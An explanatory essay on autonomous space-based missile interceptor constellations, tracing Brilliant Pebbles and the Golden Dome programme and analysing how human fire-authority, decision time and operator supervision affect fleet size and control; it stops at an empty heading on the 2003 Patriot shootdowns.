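# Autonomous defensive satellite constellations: control and accountability when no human decides to fire

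## What is an autonomous defensive constellation, and does one exist?

An autonomous defensive satellite constellation is a fleet of armed satellites that would find a ballistic missile soon after launch and destroy it without a person approving each shot. Its weapons are space-based interceptors, small spacecraft that wait in orbit and destroy missiles by colliding with them. A satellite in low orbit takes only a few minutes to pass over a launch site, so a defender needs many satellites in coordinated orbits (a constellation) to keep some always within reach. The United States designed such a fleet, Brilliant Pebbles, between the late 1980s and 1993. It is now paying companies for prototypes of another under Golden Dome, the homeland missile defence programme that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. As of mid-November 2026, there is no public evidence that any country has deployed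 an interceptor constellation.

### One engagement, from launch to collision

Infrared sensors on satellites can detect the intense heat of a missile's engines from orbit. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) describes a design in which the sensing satellites would send out an alert with data on the missile's path, and an interceptor would receive a command almost at once and fly into the missile. Designers want the collision to happen in the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, while the engines still burn and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys. After the engines stop, the warheads and decoys coast through space in the midcourse phase, which lasts much longer.

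The system has to perform several computations between the alert and the collision. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of the US Congress, described them in *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), its audit of Brilliant Pebbles. A sensor has to track the missile for several seconds before a computer can predict where it is going, which leaves less time to reach it. The software also has to label each missile separately, so that it does not confuse two whose tracks cross, and work out where each one came from, what type it is and where it is headed.

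Next, battle management, the software and staff that match sensors, targets and interceptors during an attack, assigns an interceptor to each missile. It can aim to destroy as many warheads as possible, or to avoid sending three interceptors at one missile and none at the next. The chosen interceptor leaves its orbit, uses its own sensor to correct its course in the last seconds, and collides with the missile. It carries no explosive because the speed of the collision supplies the energy. A person or a system then has to check whether the missile was destroyed, in case a second interceptor or a ground-based layer can still stop it.

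People could enter this sequence at several points. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran missile defence research at the time, was experimenting with exactly this question. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) lists the decisions under study for human commanders:

- confirming that an event is an attack
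- assessing the attack
- selecting a course of action
- controlling sensors and weapons
- setting the strategy for allocating interceptors

Confirmation and assessment belong between tracking and assignment. A commander could choose an allocation strategy minutes or months earlier. A person could also approve each pairing of missile and interceptor just before the interceptor leaves its orbit. After that, cancelling requires a working radio link and enough time and fuel for the interceptor to steer aside.

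### Automating a task and granting authority to fire

The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of detection, decision and fire. With a human in the loop, the software proposes an interceptor for a target, and the interceptor stays in orbit until an operator approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless a supervisor stops it. The supervisor's veto window is the time between the system's decision to fire and the last moment a person can cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon fires by itself and no person can intervene in that engagement.

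These terms describe who may fire, but not how much of the work is automatic. Software could detect, track, identify and assign on its own and still need a person's consent to fire. Or a commander could grant permission in advance for defined circumstances (pre-delegation), and the same software would then fire without further consent. The satellites, sensors and code could be identical in both cases.

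*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) gives a small example of the gap between detecting a possible threat and acting on it. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and nobody there had the authority to act. More automated sensors would not have given anyone that authority.

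Golden Dome's managers talk mostly about automation. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said at a missile defence symposium in August 2026 that he wants operators to be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. In September he said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, object that he has described an adjustable level of automation without deciding who adjusts it. Somebody has to judge that the threat has sped up, and somebody has to write down beforehand which engagements the system may then take and which it must refuse. The objection seems right, because an operator who selects "fully automated"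 pre-delegates authority over every shot that follows, and Guetlein did not say in these remarks who may do that.

### Brilliant Pebbles

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced an expanded missile defence research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. By 1987 the Pentagon had approved a design with interceptors in orbit. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) describes the design's problems. The interceptors were to sit in large "garage" satellites, so a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and everything in it. The garages were also very expensive. To save money, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) moved most of the sensing and fire control to 18 tracking satellites, but these became a new weakness. George Monahan, who later headed the SDIO, called them "fat, juicy targets".

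Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed to do without the garages and the central satellites. Each interceptor would be small and cheap and would carry its own sensors and computer. At a conference in March 1988, only months after Congress had legislated on human decisions in strategic defence, Wood said that such an interceptor could do its job "with no external supervision or coaching". He considered about 7,000 interceptors reasonable. The worst attack he could imagine might require 100,000, which would have cost about $10 billion at his hoped-for price of $100,000 each. So a large part of the original case for autonomy was about cost and survival, since an enemy could not disable the fleet by destroying a central controller.

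The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) put Brilliant Pebbles into its main design in January 1990. The Pentagon expected the change to cut the cost of an initial defence from $69 billion to about $55 billion. The SDIO said that year that the fleet would have "several thousands" of single interceptors, each inside a "life jacket" that supplied power, cooling and communications until the interceptor shed it to attack. Two groups of outside experts, the JASON science advisers and the Defense Science Board, had reviewed the concept in 1989 and recommended further research.

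As the Soviet threat receded, President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme in January 1991 towards defending against limited attacks. The Department of Defense's *Conceptual And Burden Sharing Issues Related To Space-Based Ballistic Missile Defense Interceptors* (1992) defines these as attacks with up to 200 warheads, including accidental and unauthorised launches, and argues for about 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles to meet them. The new aim was to stop almost every warhead in such an attack, whereas the older design had accepted that more than half the warheads in a massive Soviet attack would get through.

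By this time Wood's originally unsupervised interceptor needed a human to enable it. GAO reported that the interceptors could select their own targets and leave their orbits "once enabled by human command". A ground station would send the command to an interceptor in position to receive it, and the interceptors would relay it to their neighbours until the whole constellation had it. The SDIO estimated that this would take a few seconds. Ground control could then assign targets, or each interceptor could choose its own, using its sensor data and what it knew of the positions of the interceptors around it.

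Under the second arrangement, a person would have decided once, for the entire fleet, to fight, and software would have chosen which missiles to attack and which interceptors to use. No human would have been in the loop, since nobody would have approved each engagement. Whether a human would have been on the loop or out of it depends on whether operators could have withdrawn the authorization, or recalled a single interceptor, after the enabling command, which GAO's description does not specify.

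In the SDIO's simulations, the constellation became less effective the longer release authority took to arrive from the ground. The SDIO expected this result to shape the design of battle management.

The SDIO's estimates of how well Brilliant Pebbles would have worked came almost entirely from simulations. Using Air Force data on 79 Iraqi missile launches from the 1991 Gulf War, the SDIO calculated that the system would have intercepted about 69 of the missiles. In other simulated attacks, the interceptors stopped every missile fired from Libya at Great Britain and almost two-thirds of those launched by a submarine off the US coast.

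But the people who ran the simulations had put much of the success in by hand. The director of one of the SDIO's architecture studies told GAO that his group assumed perfect detection, tracking and interception, so that its results were the best anyone could possibly expect. Other runs gave each interceptor an 80 or 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. GAO's auditors pointed out how demanding that is. A kill requires a chain of successes, and if there are five links, each with a 90 per cent chance, the chance of the whole is

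$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

Many runs also assumed perfect and timely communications. As of March 1992, nobody had built and tested an integrated, operational interceptor, so there were no measurements to check these numbers against.

Flight tests provided little evidence that Brilliant Pebbles would work as planned. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) found that the SDIO's schedule would have it paying contractors to improve the design before Livermore had fully demonstrated that the design worked. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) reviewed seven flights between January 1990 and March 1992. The flights covered early versions of three kinds of interceptor, including Brilliant Pebbles, and GAO concluded that some of the claims made for them were overstated. None of the flights tested whether a large fleet could sort out many missiles by itself, which is the capability that matters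 most for human control. GAO had already observed that nobody could demonstrate the larger system to which Brilliant Pebbles belonged outside an actual missile attack. Wood had predicted in 1988 that the problems of reliability and testing would become manageable or vanish in a fleet of independent interceptors, but by 1992 there was very little evidence for this.

Baucom attributes the end of Brilliant Pebbles to opposition in Congress and a lack of interest in the Clinton administration, so the cancellation is poor evidence that autonomous interceptors cannot work. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was one obstacle, and SDIO officials said that full-scale development would require the United States to amend or abandon it. In 1991 Congress backed an early defence of the United States without space-based interceptors. The Secretary of Defense declared the "Star Wars era" over in May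 1993, and GAO recorded that the Pentagon turned Brilliant Pebbles from a weapon it meant to buy into a technology programme with much less money.

### The Golden Dome interceptors

The US Space Force runs the present programme. In April 2026 it announced agreements with 12 companies, including SpaceX, Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, to develop prototype interceptors. Tingley (2026), in *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome ready by 2028*, reports that the Space Force wants the interceptors to hit missiles in the boost and midcourse phases, and hypersonic weapons in the glide phase, when they manoeuvre at high speed towards the target.

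Reports put the value of the agreements at $3.2 billion, but this is better read as a ceiling. Gopalaswamy and Dant write "up to $3.2 billion", and the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the sum as the total in prizes that the Space Force expects to pay. The companies earn the prizes by passing four tests, which the programme calls gates. Guetlein has explained them as follows, according to Defense Daily:

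| Gate | What a company has to do |
|---|---|
| One | Settle the design and test components |
| Two | Build a capability that can go into space |
| Three | Prove that it works in space |
| Four | Prove that it works as part of the wider Golden Dome system |

Gate One closed in August 2026 and all 12 companies moved on. The requirements were modest. The Arms Control Association, citing Bloomberg, reports that the ground tests involved moving data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion, and that not every company had to show the same things. Guetlein had not seen the results when he announced that all the companies looked set to continue.

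Gate Two requires the companies to fly their hardware and send an interceptor to a designated location in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get $40 million more. These flights are due to begin in 2027. Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Targets Next Year For On-Orbit SBI “Capability”* reports that Northrop Grumman says it will have interceptors in orbit by then, at least for demonstration, though the company is describing its own product during a competition.

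The Space Force has promised to demonstrate an "initial capability" in 2028. But the final test, in which the system would have to detect a missile in flight and destroy it, is not due until 2029, and purchases could start in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov, citing Bloomberg. Golden Dome as a whole also has a target of summer 2028 for its first operational capability, but Guetlein has said that this stage will concentrate on connecting existing weapons and sensors. If the Pentagon declares Golden Dome operational that summer, that won't necessarily mean a working interceptor constellation is in orbit.

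No one has decided to build one either. Guetlein says the Pentagon will decide after the fourth gate, based on whether the interceptors are affordable and can be produced in large numbers. Scoles reports that Todd Harrison, a defence analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, calculates that it would take about 1,900 interceptors to keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, which is enough for one incoming missile. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, estimates that about 7,800 would be needed for ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together.

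It is harder to find out what the Pentagon has done about the decision to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contract awards for a rule connecting a sensor to an interceptor, or a test of such a rule, and found neither. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, says the command and control system has been through several tests and "passed with flying colors", according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Both can be true, because a system can relay messages reliably before anyone has decided what it may do on its own. Too few details are public for outsiders to tell whether the tests addressed that question.

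Funding problems may disrupt the schedule. Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, and $5.6 billion of that year's missile defence money was for the interceptors. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in ordinary appropriations and another $17.1 billion through reconciliation. Guetlein warned in August that the funding dispute put the programme in jeopardy, and Senator John Thune, the majority leader, indicated in September that the programme was unlikely to get the $17.1 billion.

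By November the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that restricts spending until Congress agrees on a budget. Holmes said on 16 November that this did not worry her because the programme had already committed all its funds to contracts. The same week, Senate appropriators released a bill that would add $9.4 billion, abolish Golden Dome's separate budget lines and require an independent cost estimate within 90 days of enactment. DefenseScoop notes that Guetlein puts the cost of the architecture at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office has estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The prototypes therefore look fairly safe for now, but the constellation itself would need money from later Congresses, and probably from a later president. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reports that a former Pentagon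 official has doubts about this, partly because of the price and partly because the programme's branding ties it so closely to Trump.

### The weapons that are already in orbit

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said in a speech that the United States now has "on-orbit space control weapons" that can protect American forces from an adversary's hostile acts. Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, calls this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement so far that it operates offensive capabilities in space. Meink called the phrase "very well thought out", but Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, reports that he did not say how many weapons there are or when they were launched, and refused to discuss their type or whether they had been tested.

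Meink's statement probably does not mean that the interceptors are in orbit. Space control is the military's term for protecting its own use of space and denying that use to an enemy, so the natural targets of such weapons are satellites and their signals rather than missiles. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested that Meink might have meant jammers, which block radio signals and create no debris, though she made clear that this was a guess. Meink gave better evidence the same day, when he said that the space-based interceptors had gone from "initial contract to flight-ready hardware in less than one year" (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). "Flight-ready" implies that the hardware had not yet flown. A fleet of the size that Harrison or the Congressional Budget Office has in mind would also take many launches,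 which other countries and amateur observers would probably notice.

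## Why take the human out of the decision?

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for only three to five minutes. A boost-phase defence has to detect the missile, work out where it is heading and fly an interceptor into it within that time, so every second a person spends deciding leaves the interceptor less time to reach it. The programme cannot easily avoid this limit, because President Trump's January 2025 order asked for interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept" (quoted in Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*).

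The most detailed public figures come from two studies by the American Physical Society, the professional body of US physicists. *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004, with results first released in 2003) modelled attacks from North Korea and Iran. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) applies similar methods to missiles that North Korea has since tested. Both studies count satellites in the same way, and Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, helped to lead both, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

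### The time budget

The defence cannot fire as soon as a missile leaves the ground. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) explains how the first study estimated the delay. The study group assumed infrared satellites better than any then in service, scanning the Earth once a second. Even these could not see a rocket through dense cloud, so the group assumed that they would first detect it at an altitude of 7 km. At that point the rocket is only a bright spot, which a jet aircraft or a large fire can also produce. The software has to track the spot until its speed shows that it is a large rocket and its path shows roughly where it is going. Until then, the defence has no "firing solution", a direction in which to send an interceptor.

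The group found that with such sensors, a firing solution would take about 45 seconds from launch for a solid-fuelled missile and 65 seconds for a liquid-fuelled one, which accelerates more slowly. The warning satellites in use at the time would have needed another 30 seconds.

The interceptor also has to hit the missile before its engines stop. The collision will probably wreck the booster but leave the warhead intact, so it has to happen before the warhead is moving fast enough to reach the United States. Barton and colleagues calculated that a missile could reach this speed as early as 40 seconds before it would normally burn out. Waiting until just after burnout would gain almost no time, because the missile could then release its warheads and decoys in less than a second.

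The 2025 study gives these times for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18:

| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
| Earliest moment to fire | 65 | 45 |
| Latest useful interception | 285 | 165 |
| Engines burn out | 289 | about 170 |
| Time left for deciding and flying | 220 | 120 |

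The last useful moments in the table apply only if the defence leaves Alaska and the northern parts of the other states unprotected. Protecting Alaska as well would take away another 20 to 25 seconds.

The two minutes left against a Hwasong-18 have to cover both the decision and the interceptor's flight. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor has 90 seconds to fly. There is no time to fire, see whether the shot worked and fire again, so Barton and colleagues concluded that the defence would get one shot or one volley. They also concluded that the decision to fire would have to be "almost automatic".

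In both studies, "decision time" includes human deliberation and any extra time needed to check whether the rocket is an ICBM, another kind of missile or a decoy, and whether the defence is working properly. The earlier study also counts communication delays. Even a fully automatic system would therefore need some decision time, so the case with none is an ideal that real software could only approach.

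### What a delay costs in satellites

A defence can make up for lost time by keeping interceptors closer to the missile, which in orbit requires more of them. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* reports that an interceptor is within range of a given place on the ground for only seven to ten minutes per pass. Engineers call the resulting need for extra satellites the absentee ratio.

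A simplified calculation shows how much a delay matters. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds, the defence needs 45 seconds to detect and track it, and the interceptor averages 4 km/s. If a person takes $t$ seconds to decide, the interceptor can reach

$$r = 4 \times (180 - 45 - t)\ \text{km}.$$

Each interceptor therefore covers a disc of radius $r$, whose area is proportional to $r^2$. The number of interceptors needed to cover a given region is roughly proportional to $1/r^2$:

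| Decision time | Time to fly | Reach | Size of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 135 s | 540 km | 1 |
| 30 s | 105 s | 420 km | about 1.7 times as large |
| 60 s | 75 s | 300 km | about 3.2 times as large |

A minute of deliberation would more than triple the fleet, although nothing about the missile, the sensors or the interceptor had changed.

This simplified calculation treats the satellites as evenly spread and ignores the difference in height between satellite and missile. It also assumes that every interceptor works and can hit the missile at the very end of the burn. The disc moves because an interceptor keeps its satellite's orbital speed, so its reach must be measured from where the satellite would have been at the moment of collision.

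The most important simplification is the constant average speed, which understates how much a decision delay increases the fleet size needed. The 2025 study assumes an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g, ten times the acceleration of gravity, up to 4 km/s. This takes about 41 seconds, during which the interceptor covers half the distance it would at full speed, the equivalent of losing about 20 seconds of flight. Any decision delay then reduces the time it spends at full speed. When acceleration is included, a one-minute delay cuts the interceptor's reach from about 460 km to 220 km, and the fleet has to be about 4.4 times as large.

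The corrected formula comes close to the published results. For a Hwasong-15, it gives a fleet 1.38 times as large when there is a 30-second delay. The American Physical Society's fleet size for a salvo of ten rises from 4,000 to 5,500, which is the same ratio. For a Hwasong-18, the formula gives a ratio of about 2.0, and the Society's numbers give 2.25.

| Attack | Study | Interceptors with no decision time | With 30 seconds |
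|---|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled ICBM (240-second burn) | Kleppner and colleagues | about 700 | not given |
| One solid-fuelled ICBM (170-second burn) | Kleppner and colleagues | about 1,600 | not given |
| One Hwasong-15 | American Physical Society | at least 400 | at least 500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | American Physical Society | at least 1,600 | at least 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | American Physical Society | about 4,000 | about 5,500 |
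| Ten Hwasong-18s | American Physical Society | about 16,000 | about 36,000 |

Harrison's figure of about 1,900 interceptors and the Congressional Budget Office's 7,800 both fall within this range, but the first is for one missile and the second for ten. The number of interceptors needed can easily change by a factor of ten depending on the missile's burn time, the size of the salvo and the number of shots at each missile.

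The American Physical Society's numbers are probably low for the attacks considered, because they assume perfectly reliable interceptors and no countermeasures by the attacker. Kleppner and colleagues also warn that their baseline leaves out some requirements that would more than double the fleet.

The ratios are more useful than the totals because they show how much the effect of waiting for a human decision depends on the enemy's missile. Allowing 30 seconds for the decision requires about a third more interceptors against ten liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15s, and more than twice as many against ten solid-fuelled Hwasong-18s. The 2025 study's cost assumptions imply roughly $19 million to $32 million for each interceptor in orbit, so the 30 seconds would add about $30 billion to $50 billion against the Hwasong-15s and about $400 billion to $650 billion against the Hwasong-18s. Those costs would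 give a designer a strong reason to remove the human from the decision.

Neither study measured how long a person would need, though. Thirty seconds is only an example, and it might be too short for anyone to do more than agree with the computer.

### The assignment problem

The time budget applies even to a single missile. A large attack also requires deciding which interceptor should go after which missile. An attendee at a Pentagon industry day in August 2025 described the two problems as "a quantity challenge and then there's a time challenge", according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). The attendee was comparing attacks of dozens or hundreds of missiles by Russia or China with perhaps a dozen missiles from North Korea or Iran.

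Suppose 100 missiles rise within a couple of minutes. Several interceptors may be able to reach each missile, and each interceptor may be able to reach several missiles, but it can hit only one. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that interceptor $j$ destroys missile $i$ if the software sends it there, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the software does so and 0 if it doesn't. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the expected number of missiles destroyed is

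$$\sum_i \left[1 - \prod_j (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\right],$$

where each interceptor may be assigned to at most one missile. The product is the chance that missile $i$ survives everything sent at it. The software looks for the assignment that makes the total as large as possible.

Assigning interceptors to missiles is easy when there are two of each and every interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of a hit. Sending both interceptors at one missile destroys 0.96 missiles on average, and sending one at each destroys 1.6. But with ten of each there are 3.6 million ways to pair them, and with twenty of each there are more than two billion billion. A computer can find a good pairing without trying them all, but a person who looked at it for a few seconds would have no practical way to check whether it was good.

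The problem also changes while the software is solving it. Satellites move out of range and missiles approach burnout, so a pairing that was possible ten seconds ago may no longer be. Firing now can also leave a gap for a missile launched later. In the American Physical Society's model, the satellites' motion fills such gaps in about 200 seconds. The defence could handle launches spaced further apart than that one at a time, so an attacker has good reason to launch its missiles together. An attacker could also fire cheaper short-range missiles first to use up interceptors, as Barton and colleagues point out, so the software sometimes has to hold fire.

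Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude from this that there would be "no time for a human decision on each shot". That seems right for a large attack. If an operator needed five seconds to approve each pairing, 100 approvals would take more than eight minutes, and the engines would have stopped long before then. Ten operators working in parallel would still need 50 seconds and would have to avoid approving conflicting plans.

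A commander could still approve the whole defence once and leave the software to match interceptors with missiles, much as a single command would have enabled all of Brilliant Pebbles. That decision need not take longer for 100 missiles than for two. The assignment problem is therefore a good argument for automating the matching, but the case against a human decision to open fire has to be based on the time available.

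The attack in this argument is also too large for the fleets under discussion. Scoles notes that even the Budget Office's 7,800 interceptors would not be meant to stop a large Russian or Chinese strike. The American Physical Society's estimates grow in proportion to the salvo, at about 400 interceptors for each Hwasong-15, so 100 such missiles launched together from one area would require about 40,000 interceptors even if the decision to fire took no time. A smaller constellation would run out of interceptors within reach, however quickly it assigned them.

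### How much autonomy people are asking for

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, takes the strongest position. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports her view that command and control must make decisions without human input to defend the country against massed missile attacks and hypersonic salvos. She bases this on the timelines. If "decisions" includes the decision to fire, she is asking for a system with the human out of the loop, at least during such an attack.

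At a missile defence symposium in August 2025, Dan Wald, director of artificial intelligence at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, spoke of "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop' for fire control", according to Defense One. That would give people a supervisory role. But he also said that the software would "give recommendations for intercept", and somebody normally has to accept a recommendation before it is carried out, which would keep the human in the loop.

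Wald gave a reason that has little to do with missile speed, saying that such software could cut the number of people needed to complete an engagement from about a dozen to two. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, has also said that autonomy will reduce staffing and therefore the cost of keeping weapons in service, Breaking Defense reports. In the same speech she said that artificial intelligence would help to "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which leaves the choice with people. Saving staff may be a sensible aim, but the physics of the boost phase doesn't support it, and it could apply just as well to slower weapons that leave time for a person to decide.

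General Guetlein's September 2026 approach, which requires full human approval in peacetime and allows more automation as a threat speeds up, makes sense for the assignment problem because a large attack creates far more pairings than a single launch. It fits the time budget less well, because a Hwasong-18 launched without warning in peacetime burns for the same 170 seconds as one launched during a war. If the system really waits for a person in peacetime, the Pentagon must either buy enough interceptors to allow for the delay or accept that it may miss the boost phase of a surprise attack and leave the warheads to later layers. It is unclear from Guetlein's remarks which of these he intends.

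Requiring human approval in peacetime could still be reasonable. Real attacks are very unlikely then, so false alarms are presumably a larger share of all alarms, and a person's judgement may be more useful. But the requirement would weaken the defence against a surprise attack.

### Does the time limit justify full autonomy?

The time limit applies mainly to the boost phase. Barton and colleagues give midcourse defences 20 to 25 minutes to observe and intercept warheads, and the 2025 study puts the midcourse phase of a North Korean ICBM at 20 to 30 minutes. Thirty seconds of human deliberation uses a quarter of the time left against a boosting Hwasong-18, but less than 3 per cent of a 20-minute midcourse flight. In December 2025 the Space Force asked companies for midcourse interceptor prototypes, separately from the boost-phase ones it was already funding, according to Breaking Defense.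 A rule that let the whole constellation fire automatically would therefore cover midcourse interceptors, which usually have time to wait for a human decision.

Time can be short in midcourse defence too. A given satellite may be in range for only part of the flight, the warheads may be travelling among decoys, and a big attack would make it harder to assign interceptors to targets. These difficulties require fast software to sort and match targets, but they don't usually prevent a human from deciding whether to fight.

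Even in the boost phase, a defender can gain time to decide, most simply by building a larger fleet. The cost depends heavily on launch prices. The American Physical Society accepts that cheaper commercial launches might cut the cost of interceptors by a factor of ten or more, though it doubts that a military system could achieve this saving without becoming less reliable. If it could, 30 seconds of decision time against ten Hwasong-15s would cost perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion. If interceptors have become cheap, as some supporters of Golden Dome say, human approval has also become more affordable.

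A faster interceptor would also leave more time for a decision, but it would be heavier. In the worked example, an interceptor would have to average 7.2 km/s instead of 4 km/s to keep its reach of 540 km after a minute's delay. The rocket equation gives the ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass as $e^{\Delta v / v_e}$, where $\Delta v$ is the speed it gains and $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust. With an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s, the ratio rises from 3.8 to 11, so each interceptor would weigh nearly three times as much before allowing for a bigger motor. Kleppner and colleagues found that faster interceptors would also need more fuel for steering, because they would approach the missile at a higher speed. In their model, 4 km/s gave the lowest total mass in orbit, with interceptors of 820 kg each.

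Better sensors would help without making the interceptor heavier. In the 2003 study, modern warning satellites saved 30 seconds over the old ones, as much as the decision time the Society considered. According to the 2025 study, more widely distributed sensors and machine learning might save further time, though nobody has yet quantified how much. Clouds limit how much time sensors can save, as does the need to watch a rocket long enough to see its direction.

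Full autonomy would give the defender a one-time saving of perhaps 30 or 60 seconds, but an enemy could cancel most of it by building faster-burning missiles. Barton and colleagues considered boost phases as short as 130 seconds "certainly possible", and thought such missiles would be practically impossible to intercept. In the worked example, cutting the burn from 180 to 130 seconds reduces the reach from 540 to 340 km even with no time spent on a decision, and makes the required fleet about 2.5 times as large.

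Some experts doubt that boost-phase missile defence from space would work even with no human in the decision. Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say* reports that Michael Griffin, who was under secretary of defense for research and engineering in Trump's first term, and another former official question whether it is physically and technically possible at all. The American Physical Society is less absolute, but it lists problems with no demonstrated solution, including how an interceptor switches from following a missile's bright exhaust to hitting the much dimmer body beside it. If interceptors fail because of these problems, taking the human out of the decision gives up control for very little protection.

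People could also decide before the attack, through pre-delegation. A government could, for example, authorise the constellation to fire at missiles launched from a particular area during a particular crisis. This adds no time to the engagement, so the constellation could respond as quickly as one that nobody had authorised in advance. People would remain responsible for choosing the conditions, but nobody would judge whether a given launch was the kind of attack they had in mind.

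Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of incoming rockets, as a model. A radar detection can set off an alarm in seconds with no person involved, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have tested them on thousands of real launches. The example supports writing rules early, but it gives less support for automated firing, because a mistake would destroy somebody's rocket rather than send people to a shelter unnecessarily. Israel has also been able to correct its rules using experience from frequent attacks. No country has ever launched an ICBM attack on the United States, so the people writing rules for an interceptor constellation would have to rely on simulations, test flights and other countries' ordinary launches.

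## Does a supervising operator control an automatic weapon?

Moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", as Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton proposed, would leave them with a veto over shots that the software has already chosen. The value of that veto depends first on how long an operator has to use it. Suppose a sensor is following $N$ moving objects, called tracks, and $k$ operators share them equally for $T$ seconds. Each track then gets

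$$t = \frac{kT}{N}$$

seconds of one person's attention. With 100 tracks, 60 seconds and two operators, that is 1.2 seconds. Giving each track 30 seconds would take 50 operators. Even the 60 seconds is generous, since it would use up half the time available against a Hwasong-18.

When operators run out of time, the weapon holds fire on the tracks they haven't checked if it needs their approval for each shot, but fires on them if the operators only have a veto. Suppose one of the 100 tracks is a mistake and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Two operators can check four tracks in a minute, so if they pick at random they have a 4 per cent chance of examining the mistaken one. Software could list doubtful tracks first, but this wouldn't help with an object it had misclassified with high confidence.

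A supervisor could also use the full minute to decide whether to stop the entire defence with one command. But that command would cancel the 99 correct shots too, so the supervisor would need good evidence of a general fault before giving it during an attack.

### Why supervisors miss errors

Much of the public evidence about supervising an automatic weapon comes from Patriot, a ground-based system that the US Army has used against aircraft and missiles since 1984. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, which puts the human on the loop, able to abort an interceptor in flight. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described Patriot's automated operations as having "man-in-the-loop" override, although that phrase properly describes semi-automatic mode.

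John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and became less optimistic about automation over that time. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are very bad at supervising automatic systems. They have little to do for long periods, so their attention drifts. They also lose awareness of the situation and take longer to notice a problem and intervene. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

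An operator who stays alert can still fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the result as ceding control to the machine. He mostly blames the designers, who automated every function they could and left people to catch whatever went wrong, and the Army, which then trained those people in rote drills. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also traces the bias to technical design and organisations, as well as to individual users.

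Some of this trust is reasonable. Suppose that the software misclassifies one track in 1,000, and that an operator with a second or two to look misjudges one in 20, independently of the software. Over 1,000 tracks, the two will disagree roughly 50 times because the operator is wrong and roughly once because the software is wrong. An operator who vetoed every shot that looked doubtful would therefore be mistaken about 98 per cent of the time, and would soon learn to stop vetoing them. Without more time, or information that the software doesn't have, an operator can follow every procedure and still add almost nothing.

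### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

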